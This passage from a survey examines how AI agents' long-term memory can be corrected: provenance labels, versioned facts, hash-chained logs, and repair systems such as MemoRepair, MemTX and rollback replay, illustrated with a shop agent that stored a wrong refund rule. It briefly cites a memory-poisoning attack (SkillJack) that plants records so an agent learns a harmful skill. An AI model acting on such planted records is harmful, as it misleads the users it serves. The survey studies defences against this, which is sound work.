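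Agent Zero Memory separates raw sources from distilled memory in a similar way. It builds a timeline of events, a graph that connects people and projects, and a set of documents about the user on top of the raw chats and files. A fixed procedure makes the documents from the user's own notes, so no model extracts facts for them. Origin labels distinguish, among other things, dialogue, documents and the model's own inferences. The shop could use such labels to accept refund rules only from documents.

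The system also has what Zhu and Wu call a citation lock. The model that answers may cite only items it has opened, and it must decline to answer if it can't support every claim from them. They say this excludes fabrication by construction. The software can enforce the first requirement by tracking which items the model opened. The second requires judging whether those items support the claims, and a model can still open a page, cite it and misreport it.

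Agent Zero Memory answered 95.6% of LongMemEval and 93.6% of LoCoMo correctly. The best rival scores that Zhu and Wu found were 94.9% and 92.5%. The LongMemEval lead is about four questions in a single run, and the rival score came from a different test set-up. Zhu and Wu report no run without the citation lock, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from provenance.

### Separating evidence from claims

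An agent that keeps links to sources may still treat everything it retrieves as equally true. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built MEMIR, which gives each stored item one of three types. Verbatim passages are raw evidence. Cues are names, times and topics that help the agent find things. Only claims can count as facts, and MEMIR requires every cue and claim to point to at least one verbatim passage.

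When a search finds a passage or a cue, MEMIR follows its links to claims and discards results that have none. It ranks what remains, and a model picks a few claims to pass on with their evidence and dates. In one of the paper's examples, a user planned something for 3 p.m. and later moved it to 4 p.m. The search found both, and MEMIR passed on the 4 p.m. claim as the direct answer and the older one only as background.

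On LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini, a grading model accepted 89.5% of MEMIR's answers to questions that needed one fact, compared with 87.4% for the best other system. MEMIR also did better on questions about time, at 84.6% against 80.7%, but worse on questions that combine several facts, at 70.2% against 74.8%. Its lead was wider on BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about histories of 100,000 tokens each, with an average of 48.3 against 40.7. On resolving contradictions, the task closest to error correction, MEMIR scored 32.3 against 20.6, so it still usually failed.

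MEMIR's types would not have stopped the refund rule. They separate what somebody wrote from what a model concluded, but none of them records who the writer was. A source passage supports "refunds within 60 days", so the rule would have entered memory as a well-supported claim. Stopping it would also require origin labels like Agent Zero Memory's.

### Ending a claim instead of overwriting it

A source record is also incomplete if its claim is deleted when a newer one arrives. Some systems therefore keep old claims and mark them as no longer current. Zep, a memory product for agents, does this in a knowledge graph called Graphiti. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), each fact in Graphiti has four times: when the system created it, when it expired in the system, when it became true in the world, and when it stopped being true. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives "where did the user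 live in February?" as an example of a question this makes answerable after the user has moved. Graphiti also keeps the raw messages in a separate layer. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), when two facts conflict, Graphiti ends the validity of the old one but doesn't delete it.

Two pairs of dates matter because a conflict can mean different things. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, distinguish a fact that changed, a claim that was wrong from the start, and two claims that are both true in different circumstances. They warn against settling all of them by letting the newest claim win. Suppose the supervisor tells the agent on 2 June that the limit is 30 days:

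| Date stored for "refunds within 60 days" | If the shop had just changed its rule | If the claim was never true |
|---|---|---|
| Created in memory | 3 March | 3 March |
| Expired in memory | 2 June | 2 June |
| Became true | 3 March or earlier | No date |
| Stopped being true | 2 June | No date |

A system that treats every conflict as a change will store the middle column. The agent might then honour the 60-day limit for anyone who bought something in April, because its memory now records that the limit applied at the time. A correction has to remove the period of validity instead of only giving it an end date.

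Zep's test results are mixed. Zhu and Wu list published scores of 71.2% on LongMemEval and 75.1% on LoCoMo. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 cases designed to make systems fail at replacing or forgetting information. Graphiti passed 24% of the cases that depended on dates, its best category, and 13% of those where an update was worded differently. The test checked only the facts Graphiti had extracted, which drop the original wording, and not the raw messages, so it probably understates what a search of the whole store could recover. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories, which would make its stored dates much less useful.

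Keeping such a graph also uses many tokens. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement by the makers of Mem0, a rival product, of over 600,000 tokens to process one LoCoMo conversation. These conversations average under 17,000 tokens.

Kumiho, another system in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps immutable revisions and uses movable tags to mark which one is current. The tags resemble the movable pointers in a version history, but they apply to individual beliefs. Searches leave out deprecated memories unless someone asks for them.

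### When keeping everything is worse than remembering nothing

If old claims stay in the store, it matters a lot whether the agent can still read them. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an append-only memory, which the agent reads, unlike an append-only write log kept for auditing. The tasks required choosing the right tool. Each of the 50 random runs had four phases of 40 tasks, and the correct tool changed without notice in the third phase.

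| Method | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only memory | 21.0% |
| Newest successful entry replaces the old one | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clear the memory after a detected failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

An agent without memory sometimes chose the right tool anyway, whereas an agent with the old entry kept following it. Letting the newest entry win didn't help, because this version stored only successes, and the stale entry prevented any new success. Zhou and colleagues express the general condition as

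ξη > b

where ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves the stale claim, η is the probability that it follows the claim once retrieved, and b is the benefit of whatever else in memory is still correct. If an agent retrieves a stale claim in 80% of tasks and follows it in 70% of those, the rest of the memory has to raise success by more than 56 points to make up for it.

TEPA files each claim under a key, such as "refund period", and counts the later observations that agree with it (s) and contradict it (f). Its confidence in the claim is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). TEPA revokes the claim if confidence falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the claim's recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The second test matters for old claims because, after ten confirmations, it would take 25 contradictions to bring confidence below 0.3. TEPA moves revoked claims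 to an archive that people can inspect but the agent doesn't see, and can restore them if new evidence supports them.

The result is strong evidence that stale entries harm an agent that keeps reading them, but weaker evidence that TEPA would work in practice. The tool tasks used fixed programs instead of a language model and supplied ready-made keys. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, success after the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. In a test with changing user preferences, TEPA did no better overall than having no memory. On the harder questions from MemoryAgentBench, it got 4% right when answers required several linked facts and none right on the longest histories, where append-only memory got 35%.

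Slow errors are a further difficulty because TEPA acts when observations contradict a claim, and for thirteen weeks nothing contradicted the refund rule. Superseding also relies on later evidence being better than earlier evidence. On 3 March the later evidence was the customer's mistake, which could have superseded a correct 30-day rule.

### Who fills in the source record

When the model writes "source: returns policy" beside a claim, that label is also a claim and can be wrong for the same reasons. Software around the model can fill in some fields more reliably. It has access to the message the model was handling, the time and the identity of the agent that made the write, so it can store these without relying on the model's output. TierMem records its links to raw pages this way. In Supermemory, by contrast, a language model infers the links between old and new versions, according to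 Zhu and Wu, and a wrong link silently corrupts the chain.

Parent memories are harder to record because the software can record which memories were in the model's context window when it wrote a new one, but not which of them the model used. If the software lists them all as parents, the shop may get hundreds of possible descendants of the refund rule instead of twelve. If it has the model choose the parents, the list of descendants will be shorter but may omit a real one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mark links of the first kind as candidates, meaning that one item may have contributed to another but this hasn't been established. Repair, the subject of the next section, takes longer when the list is too long and leaves errors behind when it is too short.

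The record also needs controls on who may edit it afterwards. Ding and colleagues found that few works on graph memory address who has the authority to rewrite a relation or how to version the items it connects.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Anyone who can rewrite a memory can usually rewrite its source fields too. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change in the text gives a different code. Each line of the log gets the code

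hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, line n)

so that it depends on the line before it. If someone later changes the shop's write number 501 from "60 days" to "30 days", its code no longer matches, nor does any code after it. An intruder could recalculate them all, so the owner also signs the latest code with a private key and keeps the signed copy elsewhere. A Merkle tree does the same job by hashing entries in pairs until one code remains. To check a single entry in a tree over the shop's 1,401 writes, a verifier needs at most eleven other codes instead of the whole log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the works they surveyed rarely report protection of this kind.

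*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the log is gone and only a copy of the memory remains. MemMark hides a signature in the agent's choices when it writes memories. The model might offer four acceptable wordings of a memory, each with a weight, and a program uses a secret key to pick one in proportion to the weights. The choice looks random without the key, but the key's owner can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same wording. Over many writes, the choices form a 40-bit code. MemMark stores the details needed for this check with each memory, and signs a Merkle tree for each session.

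MemMark recovered the whole code from a final snapshot alone. A wrong key recovered 15% of it, and ordinary signed source fields recovered none. With half of a log and no snapshot data, MemMark recovered 51%. Heavier editing of the memories weakened the signature, and at the highest strength tested, recovery averaged 47% for one of the two memory systems. With the signature, answer quality fell slightly on average, from 28.2% to 28.0%, but on Graphiti it fell from 24.9% to 23.5%. The tests did not cover every way an attacker might strip out the evidence while keeping the memory usable.

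All these methods establish who wrote something and whether anyone changed it. Zhang, Mao and colleagues state in an appendix that a successful check doesn't guarantee that a memory is true or safe. The shop's own agent did store the refund rule on 3 March, and a customer did send the message behind it, so every signature and hash would pass. To find the mistake, the supervisor has to read the returns policy, which the record doesn't link to because the agent never opened it.

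## Removing an error together with everything derived from it

After reading the returns policy, the supervisor has to decide how to clean the memory. Deleting only the refund rule would leave the twelve memories derived from it in use, and restoring the 2 March snapshot would lose 888 sound memories. Selective repair removes or rebuilds only a known error and the memories derived from it, here 13 of 901.

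The best argument for selective repair is that its advantage over restoring a snapshot grows the longer an error goes unnoticed. Restoring a snapshot discards every memory the agent has written since the error, while selective repair deals only with the memories that came from the error, in the shop fewer than one a week.

Deleting only the source of an error can leave content derived from it in memory. *Deleting data from the graph*, a help page for the memory product Zep, warns that deleting an episode (one stored message or document) doesn't regenerate the summaries of items that other episodes also mention, so its content may survive in them. Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack, which plants records that lead an agent to learn a harmful skill. Of the attacks that worked through a skill, 80.0% persisted after the planted records were deleted.

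### Earlier systems that repaired derived data

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of how programs change their beliefs, describes the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle published in 1979. The system stores each belief with its justifications, meaning the other beliefs that support it. When a premise fails, the system follows these links and withdraws the beliefs that depended on it, unless they have another, independent justification.

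Databases have the same problem with views, which are stored query results. If a shop stores each customer's total spending and then corrects one order, the database needs to update only that customer's total. View maintenance algorithms do this efficiently, and provenance methods record which rows contributed to which result. Recovery methods such as ARIES, from 1992, write every change to a log before applying it to the data, so that after a crash the database can undo one unfinished transaction and keep the others.

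These systems had two advantages that agent memory lacks. First, they received their dependencies explicitly, as *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. An agent's dependencies are often buried in conversation. Second, their rebuilds were predictable. *MemShift* (2026) notes that view maintenance, and the build systems that recompile the changed parts of a program, benefit from discarding outdated results because rebuilding from the same inputs always gives the same output. A language model that rewrites a summary may write a different one each time and may add a new mistake. Selective repair of agent memory therefore needs good dependency links and a check on whatever it rebuilds.

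### How MemoRepair withdraws and rebuilds memories

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete procedure for repairing the memory itself. It starts when someone deletes or corrects a stored item, or changes the tool it describes, and reports that the item is no longer valid. In the shop, the supervisor reports that the refund limit is 30 days.

MemoRepair first finds the memories derived from the faulty one. It keeps two kinds of links between memories. An influence link records that the agent used one memory to make another, and a semantic link records that two memories are about similar things. The repair follows only influence links, so it reaches the twelve memories derived from the refund rule but not a note about refund emails that merely resembles it.

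It then withdraws all thirteen affected memories at once, before repairing any of them, so that the agent can't read a wrong memory during the repair. In a test without this step, the repair took about half as long, but every affected memory stayed readable throughout.

Next, MemoRepair looks for ways to build replacements from the surviving evidence, which in the shop includes the corrected rule. It recalculates a stored result if it can repeat the steps that produced it, and it regenerates summaries and procedures if enough evidence remains. Otherwise it doesn't replace the memory. It also works out the order, since it must rebuild the summary before the seven memories that rely on it.

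Each rebuild costs model calls, so MemoRepair then chooses which ones are worthwhile. It solves

maximise Σ xᵢ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)

where xᵢ is 1 if it rebuilds memory i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the value of having that memory back, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how heavily cost counts against value. There are two constraints. MemoRepair can't choose a memory that it has no means of rebuilding, and it can't choose a memory without also choosing every withdrawn memory that the rebuild needs (xᵢ ≤ xⱼ for each needed memory j).

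Suppose the shop's memories have the following invented values and costs, with λ at 0.3, the setting in the main experiments:

| Withdrawn memory | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Each of the seven memories built on the summary | 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Each of the four other memories built on the rule | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 |

The summary isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the seven memories depend on it, and rebuilding all eight gives a net value of 7 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.3. The best plan is to rebuild those eight and leave the other four withdrawn.

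The best plan is easy to see with twelve memories, but each extra memory doubles the number of possible plans. MemoRepair finds the best one by solving a minimum-cut problem, which can be pictured as a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a tap to each memory with a positive balance, and its width equals that balance. A pipe runs from each memory with a negative balance to a drain, and its width equals the loss. Pipes that cannot be cut run from each memory to the memories it needs.

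The task is to stop water from reaching the drain by cutting pipes with the smallest total width. Cutting a pipe at the tap means giving up a valuable memory, and cutting one at the drain means rebuilding a memory that is worth rebuilding only because others need it. The pipes between memories can't be cut, so any memory still connected to the tap keeps its prerequisites connected too. MemoRepair rebuilds all the memories that remain connected to the tap. In the shop, water flows through seven pipes of width 0.2 into the summary and leaves through one pipe of width 0.1. Cutting that last pipe removes the least width, so MemoRepair rebuilds the summary and all seven memories that need it. No water reaches the other four, so it doesn't rebuild them. The solution is exact only for the values and costs that somebody assigned.

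Finally, MemoRepair carries out the chosen rebuilds in order and checks each result. A recalculated result must be consistent with a replay of its steps. A regenerated procedure must have the right format and still work on test tasks. Memories that pass go back into use, and those that fail stay withdrawn along with anything that depends on them. Checking only the format gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only the tasks gave a rate of 29.8%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a memory can pass every check and still be wrong in a later situation.

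### How much MemoRepair recovers

The researchers tested MemoRepair on records from ToolBench, in which agents call online services, and MemoryArena, which has long tasks spread over many sessions. They first ran six existing memory systems on the same records and measured the leak, the share of affected memories that stayed usable after their source had become invalid. The leak ranged from 69.8% for Zep's Graphiti to 94.3% for O-Mem.

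TierMem links summaries to raw pages but has no step that withdraws a summary when its source turns out to be wrong, so it left between 88.4% and 93.9% usable. A system therefore needs a procedure that acts on provenance as well as a record of it.

MemoRepair's leak was 0%, but this result holds by construction. If the lineage is complete, the procedure withdraws every affected memory, and so would a crude method that withdrew them all and rebuilt nothing. The more informative figure is how many memories come back:

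| Test and event | Republished if every possible repair is tried | Republished by MemoRepair | MemoRepair's cost, relative to trying everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, changed tool | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
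| MemoryArena, changed tool | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

With its selection step, MemoRepair recovered at least 91% of what exhaustive repair did, at 57% to 76% of the cost. A simpler rule that picked memories by their ratio of value to cost recovered less and cost more in all six comparisons.

Even attempting every repair, however, restored fewer than half of the memories, and these percentages leave out the memories that MemoRepair abandoned at the start. In MemoryArena, almost nothing was restored after a deletion, because most affected records needed the deleted item as an input. Repair worked better after corrections because they supply a replacement. At the ToolBench rate for corrections, the shop would get back five or six of its twelve derived memories and lose the rest, which is still far better than losing 888.

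The paper also reports a task score, but the researchers calculated it from which memories were available to each task, so it doesn't show whether agents did their work better after the repair.

### When some of the links are missing

MemoRepair's 0% depends on a complete record of influence. To see what happens without one, Zhao and colleagues deleted links at random before the repair:

| Links missing | Affected memories still usable after repair |
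|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

The leak is much larger than the loss because the repair cannot reach anything beyond a missing link. If a memory is n links away from the error and each link is missing with probability p, the repair fails to reach it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. All four figures would fit single chains of roughly 18 to 21 links.

The shop's lineage is much shallower, with no memory more than two links from the refund rule. If 5% of its links were missing, the repair would overlook about one memory on average, but the damage depends heavily on which link is missing. If the agent failed to record that its summary came from the refund rule, the repair would find only the other four memories built directly on the rule. The summary and the seven memories built on it would stay active, leaving eight wrong memories in use. The supervisor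 would get no warning, because the repair would look complete after withdrawing five memories instead of thirteen.

A loss of 1% is also optimistic when a language model writes the links. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested this with an agent that publishes software. Their system, Tether, stores the result of each safety check together with the exact components that the result depended on. If a signing key is later revoked, Tether stops presenting the old "passed" results of everything that relied on the key. How many links the model recorded depended on when the user had mentioned the dependency:

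| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing items published anyway |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| One session before the check | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two sessions after the check | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The last column covers items that had failed because of something they depended on. Across the three timings, the agent published 1 of the 370 such items with complete links and 40 of the 81 with a missing link. The model lost links mostly when it had to attach them to an already stored result or find them outside the part of memory it could see. In the shop, the agent could easily record the summary's link while writing the summary, but would find it hard to add a month later.

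Extra links did much less harm than missing ones, since they made the agent repeat checks it could have skipped. This suggests that an agent should record a doubtful link rather than omit it. The extreme version of this policy is to distrust every stored result after any failure. In the main test, where links were nearly complete, that was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent should verify everything if links are incomplete and a single failure would be unacceptable. This works only where there is a source to check against. The shop's agent can consult the returns policy, but an agent that remembers what a customer said on the phone may have no such source.

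Tether also withdraws a result differently from MemoRepair. It leaves the stored entry unchanged and recalculates what is still valid each time the agent reads its memory. When withdrawals were written into memory instead, the share of failing items published because of a dependency rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that updated the memory then read values that no conversation had stated, and it left more failed components marked as sound.

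### Provisional beliefs and repair by type in MemTX

MemoRepair acts after other memories have been derived from a wrong one. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is also designed to limit how many such memories form, using an idea from database transactions. A new memory starts as a provisional record, and under the usual settings other agents can't see it until it becomes a committed belief.

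To commit "refunds within 60 days", MemTX would run four checks:

1. The agent's stated confidence has to be at least 0.6, unless the source has high authority. User input counts as high authority, so the customer's claim would pass whatever the confidence.
2. The claim's period of validity has to include the present.
3. The claim must not lose to an existing belief on the same point. A stored 30-day rule with higher authority would block it, and one with equal authority from a different source would send it to a person for review. If the shop had stored nothing about refunds, this check would find no conflict.
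4. None of the memories it came from may be awaiting withdrawal.

The customer's mistake would therefore get through in a shop that had never stored its own policy. MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while related work is still provisional. A stricter setting requires at least one belief to have reached a higher status called action-safe, but the action need not rely on that belief.

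When someone revokes a committed belief, MemTX follows the recorded links and treats each descendant according to its type:

| Type of descendant | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it for good |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until the system can rebuild it from surviving sources |
| Action that can be reversed | Logs that it needs compensating |
| Action that can't be reversed | Logs it as a leaked effect |

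The last two rows go further than MemoRepair, which repairs only the memory store. If the shop's agent had recorded each refund as a descendant of the rule, revoking the rule would produce a list of all 40. MemTX only writes the list, and someone else has to recover the money. (A later section deals with effects outside the memory.)

Li and colleagues wrote 60 test cases containing a trap, such as a corrupted tool result, and 30 ordinary ones, so that a system couldn't score well by blocking everything. MemTX beat all eight rival methods with four of the five language models tested. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it roughly tied with the best rival (75.6% against 77.8%). In a further 24 refund episodes, MemTX never allowed an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while every rival did so in 12.5% to 50% of episodes, depending on the method and model.

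Removing the step that repairs descendants lowered MemTX's task success by about eleven points. A version that revoked every descendant scored the same as the one that treated the types differently. The types do add a record of which summaries to rebuild and which actions to compensate.

The researchers also used a program to check 5.5 million possible states of the protocol, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. They found no final violation of the rule that every recorded descendant of a withdrawn belief goes out of use. The check exposed a bug in an earlier version, which they fixed. The guarantee covers only recorded descendants. In one group of harder tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method, including MemTX, failed all of these cases with every model. GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring where it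 came from, so the link that MemTX needed didn't exist.

### Descendants that are still true

A memory derived from a wrong one can still be right. Suppose one of the seven memories built on the shop's summary says "customer Lee is entitled to return her kettle". The agent wrote it because of the summary, but the order record shows that she asked to return it on day 12, which is within the real limit. MemoRepair would withdraw the memory and might then rebuild it, or might leave it out if rebuilding would take too many resources.

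StateGraph, a system proposed by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, checks for independent support before withdrawing anything. For each possible link, it asks a language model whether the later memory would still hold if the earlier one stopped being valid and nothing else changed. If the answer is no, the dependence is strict. If the earlier memory only contributed to the later one, the dependence is weak. If the answer is yes and the two memories are merely about the same subject, StateGraph drops the link. When an error is discovered, StateGraph looks for independent support again, because new evidence may have arrived. If it finds none, it invalidates strictly dependent memories and marks weakly dependent ones as uncertain.

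StateGraph infers the links from conversation, so it doesn't need an agent that declares its sources. Its designers compared it with a rival system, which they rebuilt from its published description, on 50 cases they wrote themselves. In identifying the affected memories, StateGraph's F1, a score that penalises both missed memories and false alarms, was 6.9 points higher for memories one step from the change and 26.0 points higher for those three or more steps away. Because the test was small and the designers wrote the cases, it is weak evidence of how the system would do elsewhere.

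Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a similar system on 300 questions and found that passing changes on to dependent memories had a small effect on the agent's answers. The system gave 3 wrong final answers with this step and 11 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their test supplied the correct links in advance and included the new evidence among the memories. An agent that can see the correct fact may answer well even if its derived memories are still wrong, but the shop's agent had no such help for thirteen weeks.

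### Re-running the steps that a wrong memory affected

MemoRepair repairs the memory but not the work the agent has already done with it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dependency-guided rollback repair, which addresses both. The method takes a failed run and a list of memories known to be faulty, and aims to produce a correct answer and a clean memory.

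The method builds a memory-to-action graph from the records the agent's software keeps while it runs. The graph contains the user's messages, the stored memories and every step the agent took, including its claims, plans, tool calls and answers. It links two items only if one used or produced the other, because the agent may also have done unrelated work during the run. The method finds the step that produced the faulty memory and follows the links forwards from there.

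It then checks each affected step for independent support and keeps the step if at least one of its direct sources lies outside the affected part of the graph. This test is deliberately lenient. If a travel plan fixes both a destination and a budget, one unaffected source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

The method deletes the faulty memories and quarantines some of the derived memories that have no other support. Finally, it reruns the affected steps that led to the last answer, a process the researchers call selective replay. It leaves affected answers from earlier turns unchanged.

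In one of the paper's examples, a support agent's summary correctly recorded an order's 30-day refund window until a faulty update changed it to 45 days. The method traced 21 items that might depend on the update, deleted the faulty summary and ran the update again. The new summary and the agent's new answer both gave 30 days. The method kept four other traced memories because they had independent support.

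The rule for quarantining derived memories would work less well in the shop. It uses text pattern matching to find specific details of the error, such as a number or a date, and quarantines an unsupported memory only if that memory repeats one of them. The summary "This shop is relaxed about late returns" contains no such detail, so it would stay active, as would any memory built on it that didn't mention 60 days.

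### Repairs that worked once and then failed

Wang, Yu and colleagues planted errors in 150 cases about shopping, travel and customer support. The errors were corrupted values, outdated memories, memories belonging to another user, and summaries that had drifted from their sources. After each repair, they checked the agent's new answer. If it was right, they started a fresh agent with only the repaired memory and asked the last question again. They counted the error as recurring if the wrong fact came back or the right one was missing.

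The main competing method had a language model read the failed run and plan the repair. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Repair method | Right after the repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Right both times, out of 150 | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback repair with selective replay | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 | 5.7 |
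| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair, re-running every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 | 24.0 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 49 | 4.0 |

Selective replay fixed the most answers at first, but more than a quarter of its repairs failed when the agent had to rely on the repaired memory alone. It had fewer cases that were right both times than the method it had beaten on the first measure. Re-running every step cut recurrence to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls are worthwhile for a company that needs its memory to stay correct, but not for one that wants to correct a single customer's answer today.

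Most of the recurrence came from outdated memories. The method initially got 32 of those 34 cases right, but 25 of the 32 (78.1%) failed when the question came up again. None of the repaired cases with corrupted values failed. The way the researchers planted the errors may explain the difference. To create an outdated memory, they restored the old entry and removed the newer one that should have replaced it. Deleting the old entry then left the memory with neither value, so a fresh agent had nothing to answer from unless the repair re-ran the right step. If so, some of these recurrences came from missing information rather than the old error returning.

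Results for rollback repair were more favourable with other models. Its recurrence was 9.1% with Gemini-3.6-Flash and 6.1% with Qwen3.6-27B, against 10.8% and 19.6% for the model-planned repair. The two methods fixed almost the same share of answers with Gemini, and rollback repair fixed slightly more with Qwen. All of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. On 50 further tasks adapted from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark built from records of agents at work, rollback repair fixed 68.0% with a recurrence of 5.9%, while the next best method fixed 54.0%.

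The support check also involved a tradeoff. Without it, the method fixed 88.0% of the 150 cases instead of 85.3%, but kept only 98.6% of the sound memories instead of all of them. At a 1.4% loss rate, the shop would lose about twelve of its 888 sound memories.

The tests provide limited evidence about slow errors for two reasons. First, every method received a list of the faulty memories, whereas finding the shop's faulty entry of 3 March took thirteen weeks. Second, the tests barely covered the repair of derived memories. Of the 143 derived memories that the method considered withdrawing in the 150 cases, 141 still had trusted support, and it quarantined none. It mainly deleted the known faults and reran the steps that had produced them. The shop, by contrast, has one known fault and twelve derived memories with no other support.

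## Letting users see and edit what is remembered

Snapshots, source links and selective repair all depend on somebody noticing that a memory is wrong. When the memory is about a person, that person is often the first who can spot the error. A program can confirm that a customer once wrote "I live in Leeds", but it can't detect that she moved last week. Supporters of user editing therefore want people to be able to read and correct what an agent has stored about them.

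### Why the person concerned is well placed to judge

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The entry could be wrong even if a complete source record showed the request and its date, because the user might have been asking for a friend. The user can tell immediately whether it is right, but anyone else would have to ask.

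Some entries are accurate when saved but become wrong later. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that ChatGPT stored passing complaints as lasting traits, for example that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". (They replaced identifying details in their examples with invented ones.) No check could catch this kind of error when the entry was saved, because the cough was real then and only the user knows when it cleared up.

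People are good at correcting such entries, and they also have a claim to do so. What an agent stores about someone affects how it treats them, and much of it is private. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the European Union's data protection law defines it, in 28% of the entries they studied, and 35% of their participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asks. Someone whom an agent wrongly treats as an opioid patient has a reason to want the entry changed, whether or not the company could have found the mistake more cheaply.

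User editing is also cheaper than having staff review memories. A company with a million users can't hire people to read every user's memory, but each user has to read only their own.

### Memory Sandbox, an early design

In 2023 chat assistants typically kept as much of a conversation as fitted into the context window and dropped or summarised the rest, and users couldn't tell which parts the model still had. Huang, Kamana and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Sandbox*, built a prototype that shows the conversation as blocks called memory objects. The model receives the blocks shown on the screen.

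The user can edit, delete or add blocks, and can drag them into a different order because the position of information affects how well a model uses it. Hiding a block turns it grey and keeps it from the model until the user shows it again. The user can also select several blocks for the model to summarise into one, then click the summary to open the original conversation. Dragging a block into another conversation shares it there, with a reference to where it came from.

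Two of these features help users correct errors. The link from a summary to its original lets a user check the summary, much as TierMem's links let an agent do. Hiding a memory lets a user test whether it affects an answer. A supervisor who suspects the shop's refund rule could hide it, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, some other memory is also responsible.

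Huang and colleagues left user studies to future work, so they offer no evidence that people would use the controls or understand them. The prototype ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and managed conversations that the user had open. A screen of blocks is practical for twenty messages but much less so for the shop's 901 later memories.

### What ChatGPT shows, and what it deletes

ChatGPT is the most widely used assistant and was the first to introduce memory, according to Dash and colleagues. In April 2024 OpenAI launched saved memories, a list of separate entries. It said then that these weren't linked to specific conversations, so a user could find a wrong entry without learning which chat had produced it. In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats directly. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the company began replacing the list in June 2026 with "improved memory", in which a background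 process goes through many conversations and keeps an overall picture of the user up to date. The user sees a summary of that picture, which the news site The Decoder describes as sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

Where the option is available, users can switch between the list and the summary. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company's help page, sets out the controls, some of which vary by plan and region:

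| | Saved memories | Memory summary | Past chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A list of entries | An overview that may leave details out | No list of what ChatGPT took from them |
| Correcting | Edit the entry, or tell ChatGPT it is wrong | Type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct it | Mark a chat as not relevant when it appears under an answer |
| Deleting | One entry at a time | One item, or everything shown, which also turns memory off | Delete the whole chat |
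| Earlier versions | Version history on some plans and platforms | OpenAI lists none | OpenAI lists none |
| Switching off | ChatGPT stops using the entries but keeps them | Past chats stay, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory on again | OpenAI schedules what it remembered for deletion within 30 days; the chats stay |

Deleting an entry doesn't remove what ChatGPT can work out from past chats. To remove a piece of information fully, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. They then have to look for it in the summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

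So the user has to trace by hand what MemoRepair traces with links. Deleting a chat also removes everything else in it, so a user who mentioned the cough in a long conversation about a job application has to either keep the mention of the cough or lose the discussion of the application. The shop faced the same kind of choice on 2 June with its old snapshot.

OpenAI offers a milder option, "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something but does not remove the source. In the ChronoMem tests, such instructions worked much worse than removing the memory, though ChatGPT may follow them better than the small models tested. If a user chooses this option for a false statement, the statement stays uncorrected, and ChatGPT is less likely to mention it, which would be the most obvious sign that it is still there.

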